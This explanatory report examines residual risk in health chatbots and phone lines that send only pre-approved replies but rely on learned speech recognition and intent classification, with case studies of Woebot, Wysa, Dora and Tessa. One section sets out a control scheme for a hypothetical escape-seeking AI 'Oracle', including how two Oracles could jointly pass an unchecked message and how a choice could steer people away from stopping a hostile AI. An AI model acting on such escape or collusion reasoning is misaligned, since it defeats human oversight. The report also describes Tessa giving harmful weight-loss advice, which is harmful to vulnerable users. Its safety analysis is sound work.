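# Residual risk in AI systems with fixed outputs and learned input understanding

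## How a system with fixed replies works

A fixed-output system is a conversational program that can send only messages that people wrote and approved before it went into use. The user speaks or types freely, and software works out what the user probably meant and picks a reply from a library. Health services like this design because a clinician can read the whole library in advance and remove anything dangerous. To interpret users' messages, which nobody can review in advance, the system depends on learned components, which are models that engineers fitted to examples. It is hard to predict how these models will behave on a new sentence without running them, and much of the system's remaining risk comes from them.

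### One utterance, step by step

In this invented example, an automated telephone line calls patients after minor surgery. It has 40 approved messages and makes 100,000 calls a year. In 1 call in 200, or 500 a year, the patient makes a disclosure, meaning a statement that requires action whatever the conversation was about, such as one about suicidal thoughts, abuse at home or a drug side effect. The figures are also invented, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

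On one of these calls, the line plays the question "Have you had any pain since the operation?" and the patient answers, "It hurts more than it did on Tuesday." That answer is an utterance, which is whatever the user says or types in a single turn.

A learned component, the speech recogniser, first turns the audio into text. Every later step in this design works from that transcript, so a word lost at this stage can't be recovered. A second learned component, the disclosure detector, then checks the transcript for statements that need immediate action and finds none.

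The intent classifier then assigns the utterance to a category, or intent. Here it chooses "reports pain", with a confidence score of 0.87. People wrote the list of intents, and the model learned from examples how to sort utterances into them. The classifier may be a small model trained only for this task or a large language model (LLM) whose instructions contain the list. The only text an LLM produces at this step is a label, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject any label that is not on the list. A good classifier should also recognise out-of-scope inputs, which fit no intent, such as a patient's question about hospital parking.

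Slot extraction then pulls out the details, called slot values, which here are "worse" for the pain and "Tuesday" for the comparison. Some systems use a learned model for this and others use hand-written patterns, which work well enough for details such as dates.

Content routing uses all of this, together with the earlier conversation, to choose a message or action. On the invented line, it follows hand-written rules. One rule plays message 17 and puts the patient on the nurse's call-back list if the intent is "reports pain" and the trend is "worse". Another sends any utterance with a confidence score below 0.6 to a fallback, which either asks again or passes the call to a person. Misrouting occurs when the rules pick a message or action that does not fit the patient's situation, whichever step caused the error.

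Message 17 reads, "Thank you. A nurse will ring you today about your pain." The system plays it as a recording or speaks it in a synthetic voice. The synthetic voice is a learned component, but the words are fixed.

| Step | Result in this call | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | "it hurts more than it did on tuesday" | Learned |
| Disclosure detector | No alarm | Learned, sometimes with a hand-written word list |
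| Intent classifier | "reports pain", score 0.87 | Learned model, hand-written list of intents |
| Slot extraction | Trend: worse; compared with: Tuesday | Learned or hand-written |
| Content routing | Message 17 and a nurse's call | Hand-written here; learned in some systems |
| Approved message | "A nurse will ring you today…" | Hand-written |

Working chatbots divide the job in much the same way. A 2026 review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Psychology*, describes a chatbot for people with low mood. The first of its engine's three modules prepares the text, the second extracts intents and "entities" (another name for slot values), and the third selects the response.

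A hand-written step can be wrong. The nurse's call may come too late for some patients, or the rule may miss a kind of pain that needs an ambulance. But a clinician can read the rule and object to it, and the rule always gives the same answer to the same input. The recogniser and the classifier contain nothing comparable for a reviewer to read.

### Neighbouring designs

Other designs can sound the same as a fixed-reply system to a caller. In free generation, which is how ChatGPT works, a model composes each reply during the conversation, and the user is the first person to see it. Some developers add an output filter, a program that checks each reply and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The filter removes some bad replies, but nobody has approved the ones that pass, and the filter is often a learned component that makes its own errors.

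Templates with calculated values are closer to the limit of what counts as a fixed reply. "Take [number] units tonight" has approved wording but an unapproved number, so a misheard body weight could give the patient a wrong dose in an approved sentence. A template belongs in a fixed library only if people can approve every version of it. One that inserts a day of the week qualifies because it amounts to seven approved messages. A template that inserts any number a formula produces does not belong there, and its formula needs to be checked separately.

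The first draft of a fixed reply can come from a person or an LLM. If an LLM drafts 40 messages and clinicians correct and approve them before launch, the system still has fixed outputs. If the approval instead happens automatically during the conversation, the system is generating replies and filtering them.

### Woebot, Wysa and Dora

Many mental health chatbots in the research literature use hand-written conversation logic. Of the 28 that *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens* (2026) covers, 16 used rules for the conversation, 9 mixed rules with generative AI and only 1 was fully generative. These counts are weak evidence about today's market, since 17 of the 28 were prototypes when researchers studied them. They also do not show how many of the 16 rule-based chatbots accept free text and how many offer only buttons. Three products with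 fuller public descriptions show how the design works in practice and how it has been changing.

Woebot was a mental health chatbot that launched in 2017. In *AI at Woebot Health*, Gallagher and Srinivasan (2023), two of the company's product managers, distinguished between using LLMs to interpret what users write and using them to write replies. They reported that Woebot most often used LLMs to sort a user's message into one of a given set of categories, then routed the user to content written by a human. Woebot's own detector for concerning language ran on each message before any LLM received it, so detecting danger did not depend on the LLM's interpretation. Other checks looked for off-topic messages, capped the number of turns and validated the model's output. The company used generated replies only in studies supervised by an ethics board.

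Gallagher and Srinivasan described this routing as "mitigating any risk that would stem from unexpected model outputs". It mitigates that risk for the wording of replies but not for the choice of reply, because the label is also a model output that can be unexpected, and it determines what the user reads next.

Wysa, a rival app available since 2016, took the same approach. Its co-founder Ramakant Vempati told Olsen in *Q&A*, an interview for the trade publication MobiHealthNews, that the software uses language understanding to interpret the user, while clinicians write the replies beforehand. Vempati conceded that the AI would never catch everything people say. The company therefore kept a set of utterances it knew the AI would miss, ran each new script against them, and had clinicians judge whether the replies were acceptable. Scientific American's *AI Therapy Bots Have Risks and Benefits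 and More Risks* reported that clinicians had preapproved every response from Woebot and Wysa, and that the AI only chose among them.

In 2026, neither Woebot nor Wysa is a clear example of a system with fixed replies. Woebot Health announced that it would retire its app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Wysa is still on the market. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) tested the consumer version between January and April 2026 and put its reported users at more than 6 million. But Wysa now offers a service called Wysa+, which adds LLMs to the conversation. Wysa's *Privacy & Terms (child-friendly version)* states that the AI cannot "free generate" responses as a generative chatbot does. An undated version of Wysa's privacy policy describes third-party generative AI that helps the app chat with users, with safety checks on everything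 the AI generates and review by clinical staff. Both statements can be true if the LLM interprets messages, picks among approved texts, or drafts texts that clinicians read before release, but not if a newly composed reply can go out after an automatic check and before clinicians review it. Wysa's older replies came from a fixed library, but it is unclear whether Wysa+ replies do.

Dora, at least in one version, is the clearest surviving case. The Oxford company Ufonia built it to telephone patients three to four weeks after uncomplicated cataract surgery, which replaces a clouded lens in the eye. According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the English-language version used by Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has a rule-based dialogue engine that asks the patient about five symptoms: redness,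 pain, visual problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across one's vision). A deterministic algorithm, one that always gives the same output for the same inputs, then produces a summary and a recommendation of "Pass" or "Fail" for a clinician to review.

An earlier trial protocol, *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (de Pennington, Mole and colleagues, 2021), listed speech transcription, language understanding and a machine-learning conversation model among Dora's learned components. The call began with a greeting and an identity check, went through the symptom questions and then the patient's own questions, and ended with a decision and some questions about the call itself. Dora had to classify each symptom as absent, present but not clinically significant, present and clinically significant, or impossible to classify with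 the information given. The middle two classes were hard to tell apart. Fading redness in the corner of the eye may come from the anaesthetic injection, while redness that has spread may mean infection, and patients do not describe either in textbook terms.

Five symptoms with four classes each give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. A small team could check a triage rule's answer to all of them in a few days. The step before can't be checked exhaustively, because patients can describe sore eyes in an unlimited number of ways and the system must assign each description to one of the four classes. Designers can limit the effect of errors in this step by deciding what the system does when information is incomplete. The Dutch version of Dora treats incomplete information as a possible concern, and *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (2025) notes that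 this may have increased the number of false alarms.

Sevgi and colleagues report that a planned trial of Dora in ten languages at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London will instead use an LLM to confirm the patient's identity, gather the symptoms, answer questions and summarise the clinical information. The deterministic triage step and the clinician's review will stay the same. This multilingual version is not a fixed-output system, because patients will hear sentences that nobody approved, although its decision rule is fixed. The rule will also work from information that an LLM has gathered and condensed, so misunderstood input remains a problem.

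Even in English, the fixed-output description is safe for the symptom questions in Dora's cataract call but not for everything sold under the Dora name. AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026) describes Dora in general as a combination of LLMs and deterministic controls, and reports more than 165,000 patient interactions by April 2026. It adds that Ufonia tests whether Dora's answers remain faithful to their sources, which makes most sense if a model composes those answers.

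The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared an app that uses the same split between free conversation and a fixed decision. UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 and calls the app the first medical software with patient-facing LLMs, as McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reported. The app guides patients through insulin adjustments. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation, and a locked algorithm sets the dose under a plan from the patient's doctor. Steptoe expects later products to give the model more of the decision.

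### Counting errors

Suppose the hypothetical telephone line runs its disclosure detector for a year, and staff later determine whether each of the 100,000 calls contained a disclosure. The table counts each call once, even if it contains dozens of utterances.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in the call | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No disclosure | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

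Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the detector finds, which here is 450 out of 500, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true cases, which here is 450 out of 1,445, or about 31%. Roughly two in three alarms are false, even though the detector raises a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary calls, because ordinary calls outnumber disclosures by 199 to 1. If one call in ten contained a disclosure, the same detector's precision would be 91%. Precision measured at a clinic where disclosures are frequent is therefore a poor predictor of precision on a line where they are rare.

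Accuracy, the share of all calls that the detector gets right, is misleading here. This detector scores just under 99%, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99.5% and miss all 500 patients.

The counts also depend on where the designers set the threshold. A detector typically gives each answer a confidence score, and the designers choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches some of the 50 missed calls but adds false alarms to the four or so a day that staff already handle. The score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Many models are overconfident, so their scores may seldom fall low enough to trigger a fallback rule, even one that looks cautious.

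None of these quantities measures harm. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a patient with suicidal thoughts hearing a routine goodbye. The risk from a hazard depends on how often harm follows and how severe it is. A barrier is a safeguard that can stop the error from becoming harm. For instance, the line might end every call with the number of a crisis service. If 20 of the 50 patients whose disclosures went unnoticed call that number and get help, neither the detector nor the barrier has helped the other 30. The residual risk from this hazard is the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains after all safeguards. Estimating it requires finding out what happens to those 30 people.

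## What fixing the replies guarantees and what it leaves open

Fixing the replies in advance invites a short argument for safety:

1. Every approved message is harmless.
2. The system sends only approved messages.
3. So the system is harmless.

Woebot's product managers came close to making this argument in their remark about mitigating "any risk". In almost any system that gives health advice, some approved messages can cause harm, because a sentence that helps one patient can injure another. Some systems do send only approved messages, but a software update can change that overnight.

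### Harm depends on the situation as well as the message

Let h(x, r) be the expected harm when a user in situation x receives reply r. The situation includes everything that affects the outcome, such as the state of the patient's eye and whether anyone at home would notice it getting worse. The argument holds only if h(x, r) is close to zero in every situation where the system might send r, but reviewers can check only the situations they think of while reading the reply.

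Suppose a line that calls patients after cataract surgery has two messages about redness in its library.

| Patient's situation | Hears "Some redness is normal" | Hears "Please come to the eye clinic today" |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering well | Rightly reassured | Makes a wasted journey |
| Infection inside the eye | Stays at home and may lose sight | Gets treatment |

Both sentences are accurate and courteous, so a reviewer has no reason to remove either. The serious harm comes from sending the reassuring message in response to an infected eye.

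It helps to approve each message together with a condition for sending it, such as "send this only if the redness is fading and there is no pain". But the system checks that condition using the classifier's label, not the eye itself, so the message is safe only where the label matches the situation. For example, a patient with an early infection may say, "Still a bit red, like they told me it would be." The label "mild redness" fairly summarizes what the patient said but wrongly describes the eye.

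Researchers have found that the safety of a reply also depends on context in systems that write their own replies. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) gives the example "I think so", which is innocuous until it answers a racist remark. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues had an LLM score the safety of the same health and money advice twice, once for a generic user and once with a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, the score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The team did not validate the LLM's scores against human experts, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size. A clinician who approves a library of replies in advance must also judge them without a profile of the person who will receive them. Designers can't count on users to supply the missing context, because the gap did not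 fully close even when the team added up to five personal details to the questions.

With eating disorders, a reply that suits one user can harm another. Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 eating disorder clinicians, researchers and advocates for *From Symptoms to Systems*. One psychologist said that a donut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Another described a teenager who asks which warning signs parents should look for so as not to show them. Any reviewer would approve a list of warning signs as standard educational content, but it would help that teenager hide the signs.

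Writers can make a message safer in more situations. For example, "Some redness is normal, but ring this number now if it spreads, hurts or blurs your sight" does less harm to a patient with an infection. But it also worries some patients who are recovering well, and it still relies on the infected patient to recognise the symptoms.

### What the guarantee covers

If the software sends only messages from its library, it cannot make up a dose, a study or a telephone number, insult a user, or write instructions for self-harm. People can also review everything it might send. A library of 40 messages of 20 words each contains 800 words, which a clinician can read in a few minutes.

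Fixed replies protect against invented facts, but an approved reply can still be false. The library can contain an outdated fact, which the system will keep sending until somebody corrects it. Some approved sentences also describe the user or promise an action, and these can be false when the system sends them. For example, "A nurse will ring you today" is true only if the software has put the patient on the nurse's list.

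The early records of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, show what fixing the replies leaves open. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed up to 52,129 comments that 2,409 users sent in 2019 and 2020. Tessa's replies were prewritten at the time, and a learned component helped select them by sorting users' comments into positive, negative and unsure.

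Tessa could choose the wrong reply. It asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa gave the scripted reply that it was "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user declined a challenge with "No, sorry" and received "Great!", because the software had classed the refusal as a yes.

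The fixed replies could also lack a message that a user needs, which matters most when the missing message is for an emergency. When asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa's reply offered a pat on the back for the hard work. The team replaced the praise with thanks for taking the time to think about it. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the new reply still did not address the user's plan not to eat.

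Messages that would each suit some user can still make a bad sequence. A user wrote that negative talk about bodies was "only hurting myself", and the phrase triggered Tessa's crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts. The user said no. The conversation then looped for ten more lines until the user gave up and never came back.

Finally, the software could send an approved reply but fail to act on the user's request. One user typed "STOP" and confirmed that they wanted no more contact. Tessa sent an approved acknowledgement but then asked about the eligibility survey again, because the opt-out function was broken. Reviewing the wording could not have caught this, since the fault was in what the software did after sending the reply.

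### How much a choice can convey

A system that only chooses among fixed messages still conveys information by its choice. Picking one of k messages carries up to log₂(k) bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A library of 40 messages gives up to 5.3 bits a turn, or 53 bits over ten turns. That is about 10¹⁶ possible sequences, too many for anyone to review. The system reaches this maximum only if all the messages are equally likely, and on most calls they are not. But even a wrong one-bit choice can do great harm. Choosing between "Some redness is normal" and "Please come to the eye clinic today" decides whether a patient with an infection gets treatment.

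Researchers studying how to control very capable AI reached the same design because of a different concern. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an Oracle, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. They assumed that, in the worst case, it is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping human control, and could write an answer that would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth Oracle must pick its answer from a short list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The list prevents the Oracle from giving the persuasive answer, though it may still have the goal of escaping.

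The design depends on two conditions. The Oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, because otherwise the Oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. People must also be able to check each answer before they use the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the second condition with a question that has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, when people trust only messages of 5 bits or fewer. If people ask two Oracles for 5 bits each and can't verify one half before the other arrives, the two Oracles can assemble a 10-bit message that nobody cleared. In the paper's notation, the set of paired answers L × L can be unsafe even when the set of single answers L is safe.

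The proposal protects people from text that an AI composes to manipulate them. The short list of allowed answers does not make the chosen answer correct, and the design relies on the reward for that. An Oracle asked which share will do best might also make its answer come true, because investors buy the share it names. In a 2019 post, *Contest*, Armstrong conceded that such answers are self-confirming and that the short list rules out many useful questions. A reader replied that the choice itself could do damage, because an Oracle asked to recommend one of several plans could steer people away from the one that would stop a hostile AI.

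A follow-up line for patients has almost the opposite problem. Its intent classifier makes mistakes but has no plan to escape, so the fixed list of replies removes a danger that was already small. The danger patients face is that the classifier will choose the wrong reply. The line also fails to meet the condition about checking, because it may send ten messages before anyone finds out whether the first one fitted.

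### Tessa after the upgrade

Whether a system sends only approved messages depends on the software running at the time. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) funded the development of the chatbot Tessa and offered it to the public from February 2022. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, operated it. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, said that "by design" Tessa could not go off the rails.

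In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa for help. Tessa advised her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. The psychologist Alexis Conason wrote to Tessa that she had an eating disorder, and it still advised her to count calories, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023). NEDA announced on 30 May that it had taken Tessa down.

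The explanations changed over the following days. NEDA told Cheddar that somebody had hacked the chatbot. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". According to Thompson, Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said he was still trying to work out how a closed system had delivered such content.

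Rauws then gave the account that has lasted, which is that a 2022 "systems upgrade" by Cass included an "enhanced question and answer feature" for Tessa (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI*, 2023). The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could compose new replies. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot’s AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue*, summarising reporting by The Wall Street Journal, added that NEDA believed the original version was still running.

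This account deserves more trust than the suggestion that hackers were involved, because Rauws's admission reflected badly on Cass and NEDA accepted it, though they disagreed about who had authorised the upgrade. Scientific American instead described software that chose badly among vetted texts. That fits the chatbot's praise for "Don't eat", which dates from the scripted period, but it conflicts with what both Rauws and Thompson said about the diet advice.

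An earlier complaint remains unresolved. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws said this text was "pre-scripted" and did not involve generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the design team had written it. Both could be right, since Tessa also drew on ready-made modules from the company's wider platform. In that case Tessa was sending fixed text that its clinical designers had never approved, so the argument from approved messages had failed before a model generated any of the text.

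Rauws told The New York Times that the new feature had strayed from its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. NEDA counted 28,000 messages to Tessa over the holiday weekend when the complaints spread. Nobody has said how many of those the feature answered, but if it answered all of them, that rate would mean 28 bad replies.

Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, warned that results for one version of a chatbot may not hold after an upgrade. They also argued that Tessa had never been truly rule-based, since a learned algorithm judged the tone of users' comments. However, that algorithm helped to select replies and did not write them. A few lines of code can detect the change that came with the upgrade by comparing each outgoing message with the library, character by character, and blocking any that does not match. This check has to sit where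 the supplier's updates cannot alter or bypass it.

Fixing the replies would not have made the diet advice safe to approve. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Winecoff and Klyman that a chatbot's reply might match the guidelines for the general population but be "just wrong for this population". A dietitian reviewing the same calorie advice for a general wellness app might well have approved it for the library.

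### The best case for fixed replies

A fixed library L does put a limit on harm. In any situation x, a single reply can do no more harm than the worst message in the library would do there:

h(x, r) ≤ the largest value of h(x, r′) for any r′ in L.

This limit holds however badly the learned components perform, even if they choose replies at random or an attacker controls them. Reviewers can lower the limit by finding the message that sets it and rewriting or deleting that message. Free generation has no comparable limit, because the model might write almost anything. The limit applies to one reply at a time, so it does not cover sequences of replies or the actions associated with a reply.

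Reviewers can also check each message against each kind of situation. With 40 messages and 30 kinds of situation, there are 1,200 pairs, which a clinician could judge in 20 hours at one a minute. The 30 situations will not cover everything patients bring, but the list of messages is complete, which it could not be if the system generated its replies.

Fixing the replies also eliminates whole kinds of failure. Winecoff and Klyman sorted the risks that generative AI poses to people with eating disorders into seven categories, including tips for hiding symptoms, instructions for vomiting and images that idealise emaciated bodies. No competent reviewer would let these into a library of fixed replies. The remaining risks are subtler: general health advice that reaches the wrong person, praise for a harmful plan, and exercises that draw too much attention to the body.

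The remaining failures are also easier to repair, because correcting a message corrects it for every user. Tessa's designers spent at most 60 hours reading transcripts over six months, rewrote replies that had not worked as intended and switched off modules that kept interrupting. In the 26,305 lines of user comments they reviewed after 10 March 2020, they found only a few minor errors. They had no scoring scheme and did not measure how often the reviewers agreed, so the result reflects their own judgement of what counted as minor. They also warned that errors multiply as conversations grow longer and more complex, which is why they kept Tessa's short.

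The public used JEM, a rule-based chatbot that teaches people about eating disorders and body image, in 8,194 sessions during its first six months in Australia and Canada (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026, *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*). When JEM cannot match a typed message to a prepared answer, it says so, points the user to its buttons and lists crisis services. Users reported no adverse events. But they were anonymous, nobody monitored the conversations, and a user whom JEM had misunderstood would have had to notice the mistake and report it.

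## Speech recognition errors that change meaning

A typed chatbot such as JEM receives the words the user wrote, but on a telephone line the speech recogniser can miss or replace the word that determines the right reply. Engineers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which weights every word equally. A low WER therefore does not show whether the remaining errors are harmless or dangerous.

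### What word error rate counts

To calculate the rate, engineers line up the transcript with the words the speaker actually said. They count the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divide by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a patient says "There is some extra bleeding" and the recogniser writes "There isn't some extra bleeding". One of the five words is wrong, so the WER of this utterance is 20%. If the patient speaks 200 words in total and the recogniser gets all the others right, the WER of the call is 0.5%. Dropping an "um" would give the same score, but this error makes the line treat a patient who is bleeding as one who is not.

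Few recognisers have an error rate near 0.5%. The best recognisers average about 4.4% on a public set of tests, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), compared with 20–30% for the best systems of 2005. The top system's rate is about 2% on speech read aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech, which is how patients speak on the telephone. Even at 5%, a 200-word call contains ten errors, so safety depends on which words are wrong.

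Speech recognition errors often fall on important words. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested three automated agents that negotiate freight prices. Two of them, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, used the same commercial recogniser. Their word error rates were 6.03% and 4.93%, but their error rates on sums of money were 13.01% and 12.61%. The third, OpenAI's GPT-Live, takes in audio directly and had lower rates of 1.47% for words and 2.86% for sums of money. All the recordings came from one man with a headset, so the rates may not hold for other callers. The gap between amounts and other words is more informative because it appeared within the same calls. A health service could likewise count errors on negations, numbers and symptom words separately.

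### Six kinds of dangerous error

The first four examples in this table come from *Beyond WER*, for which Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to recordings of medical consultations. The last two are invented. All of these errors can occur without an attacker altering the audio.

| Error | Patient's words | Transcript | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation lost or added | "I don't see that larger circular rash" | "I see that larger circular rash" | False alarm |
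| Wrong number or unit | "3 or 4 flights of stairs" | "three or four steps" | Mild breathlessness looks severe |
| Wrong time span | "the last two hours" | "the last two days" | Sudden pain looks less urgent |
| Background speech | "this dull ache in my right ankle" | The same, plus "I take Metformin" | A drug the patient doesn't take |
| Invented text | (silence) | "Okay" | The line moves on |
| Early cut-off | "No… well, only at night" | "No" | The line records no pain |

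Jiang and colleagues found that even without added noise, 19.12% of consultations had at least one clinically relevant finding with its negation wrong. A recogniser can also turn a similar-sounding word into a negation. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* reports that "nodal metastasis" was transcribed as "no metastases".

Fixed-output lines ask many yes-or-no questions, and callers often answer with sounds rather than proper words. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, reports that Google and Amazon recognisers got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong in over 90% of cases, usually by deleting or distorting the sound. Deletion is safer than distortion because the line can detect a missing answer and repeat the question.

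Numbers are prone to recognition errors when speakers correct themselves. In one of the freight calls, the caller asked for eighteen thousand pesos, then corrected it to eighteen thousand five hundred. The recogniser dropped the "five hundred" from 20 of 26 transcripts in the Pipecat and LiveKit calls. In 11 of the 12 cases where the agent's reply showed which amount it had understood, it was the original one. The same error could occur when a patient says "two tablets, no, two and a half".

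Speech recognition also makes errors when people spell words aloud. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of voice agents, found that transcription errors were most common when callers spelled out names or email addresses to prove their identity. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* describes a patient who correctly spelled "radio" backwards as a test of concentration, but the transcript contained only three of the five letters, so a rule that scored the transcript would have recorded a failure.

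Background speech can cause software to enter a true statement in the wrong person's record. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* found that the software it tested attributed 2.2% of words to the wrong speaker in simulated consultations. At home, the background speech might come from a television or a spouse who answers for the patient.

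Voice systems cut callers off early because of the rule they use to decide when a caller has finished. *Voice Agents* (2026) explains that many systems wait for a pause, and that a short wait interrupts slow speakers while a long one delays every reply. In *Streaming Endpointer for Spoken Dialogue using Neural Audio Codecs and Label-Delayed Training* (2025), the better detectors cut in too early 4.76–9.64% of the time. Complete voice agents vary far more. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) measured interruptions in 13.5% of turns for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and 47.9% for Ultravox.

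Software can split a caller's speech without losing any of it if it keeps listening. The Pipecat agent's detector split the caller's lines 513 times in 77 calls, but the agent joined the pieces before it answered.

Timing can also change the meaning of a correctly transcribed word. People say "ok" to show that they are listening, but a voice agent can take it as agreement. In a separate test of 15 calls per agent, the Pipecat agent closed a deal on an "ok" spoken over it in three calls, and the LiveKit agent did so in two. In one of these five calls, the agent registered an agreement at 16,500 pesos with a caller who had asked for 18,000. On a health line, an agent with the same fault could record "mm-hm" as consent, or as a yes to a question the patient has not yet heard.

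### Text invented during silence

Some speech recognisers write fluent sentences when nobody has spoken. The best-documented case is Whisper, an open OpenAI model that many companies build into their products. One part of Whisper encodes the audio, and another predicts the next piece of text from that encoding and the text so far. When the audio contains little clear speech, the prediction depends mostly on which words usually come next in written text, so the model produces a plausible phrase instead of stopping.

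Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 recordings of room noise, and it wrote words for 26 of them (61.9%). It also wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips. Other teams report different rates for the same model, partly because they use different sounds and some count a lone full stop as text. For example, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3%.

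Invented text is much rarer in recordings of people talking, but it still occurs. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those were harmful in some way. Speakers who paused for longer had more invented text in their transcripts. The rate also varies by recogniser. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, an older Whisper model invented text in 28.5% of records, while nine other tools did so in 0–0.5%.

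The phrases that Whisper invents include acknowledgements, which are among the worst errors for a phone line that asks fixed questions. If a patient goes quiet after a question about suicidal thoughts, an invented "okay" hides a silence that may be the most important part of the call.

Training a recogniser to output nothing when there is no speech can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included audio without speech. It wrote words for 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained models on both audio without speech and real speech, including recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best one wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.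 *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes adjusting the model's internal activity instead, which cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%.

A phone line can add a simpler safeguard by accepting an answer only when a separate detector has found a voice in the audio. The detector can miss a quiet voice, so if it finds none, the line should ask again or bring in a person.

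### How clinicians rated the errors

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether word error rate (WER) reflects the clinical importance of recognition errors. Several of them work for Ufonia, which makes Dora. They ran patients' speech from 21 real Dora calls and 21 mock general practice consultations through recognisers from Google and Deepgram. An LLM conducted these Dora calls, but the team studied only what the patients said, so the results also apply to phone lines with fixed replies.

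The team discarded every utterance that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly and added some with high error rates, for a total of 298. Two eye doctors compared each transcript with what the patient actually said. They judged whether someone who read only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently and, if so, whether the difference had minimal or significant clinical impact.

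The doctors gave the same rating to 79% of the utterances. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54. They mostly disagreed over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. They then met and settled on a single rating for each utterance.

WER correlated only weakly with those ratings. Its Kendall correlation was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match. The best of the 28 metrics the team tried, a small model that checks whether one sentence implies another, reached 0.42.

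In one mock consultation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat, which can be signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient's reply began "Not throat", which the recogniser transcribed as "not so". The word error rate (WER) was only 12%, but the doctors rated the impact as significant. Another patient said "been feeling fine", which became "it's sitting fine". That utterance had a higher WER, 33%, but no clinical impact.

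The low correlation applies to utterances that already contain an error. Leaving out the perfect transcripts probably made WER look like a worse predictor than it would on whole calls, where a lower rate means fewer chances of a dangerous mistake. A risk estimate also needs the frequency of such mistakes in a typical call, which cannot be determined from the 298 utterances because of how they were selected.

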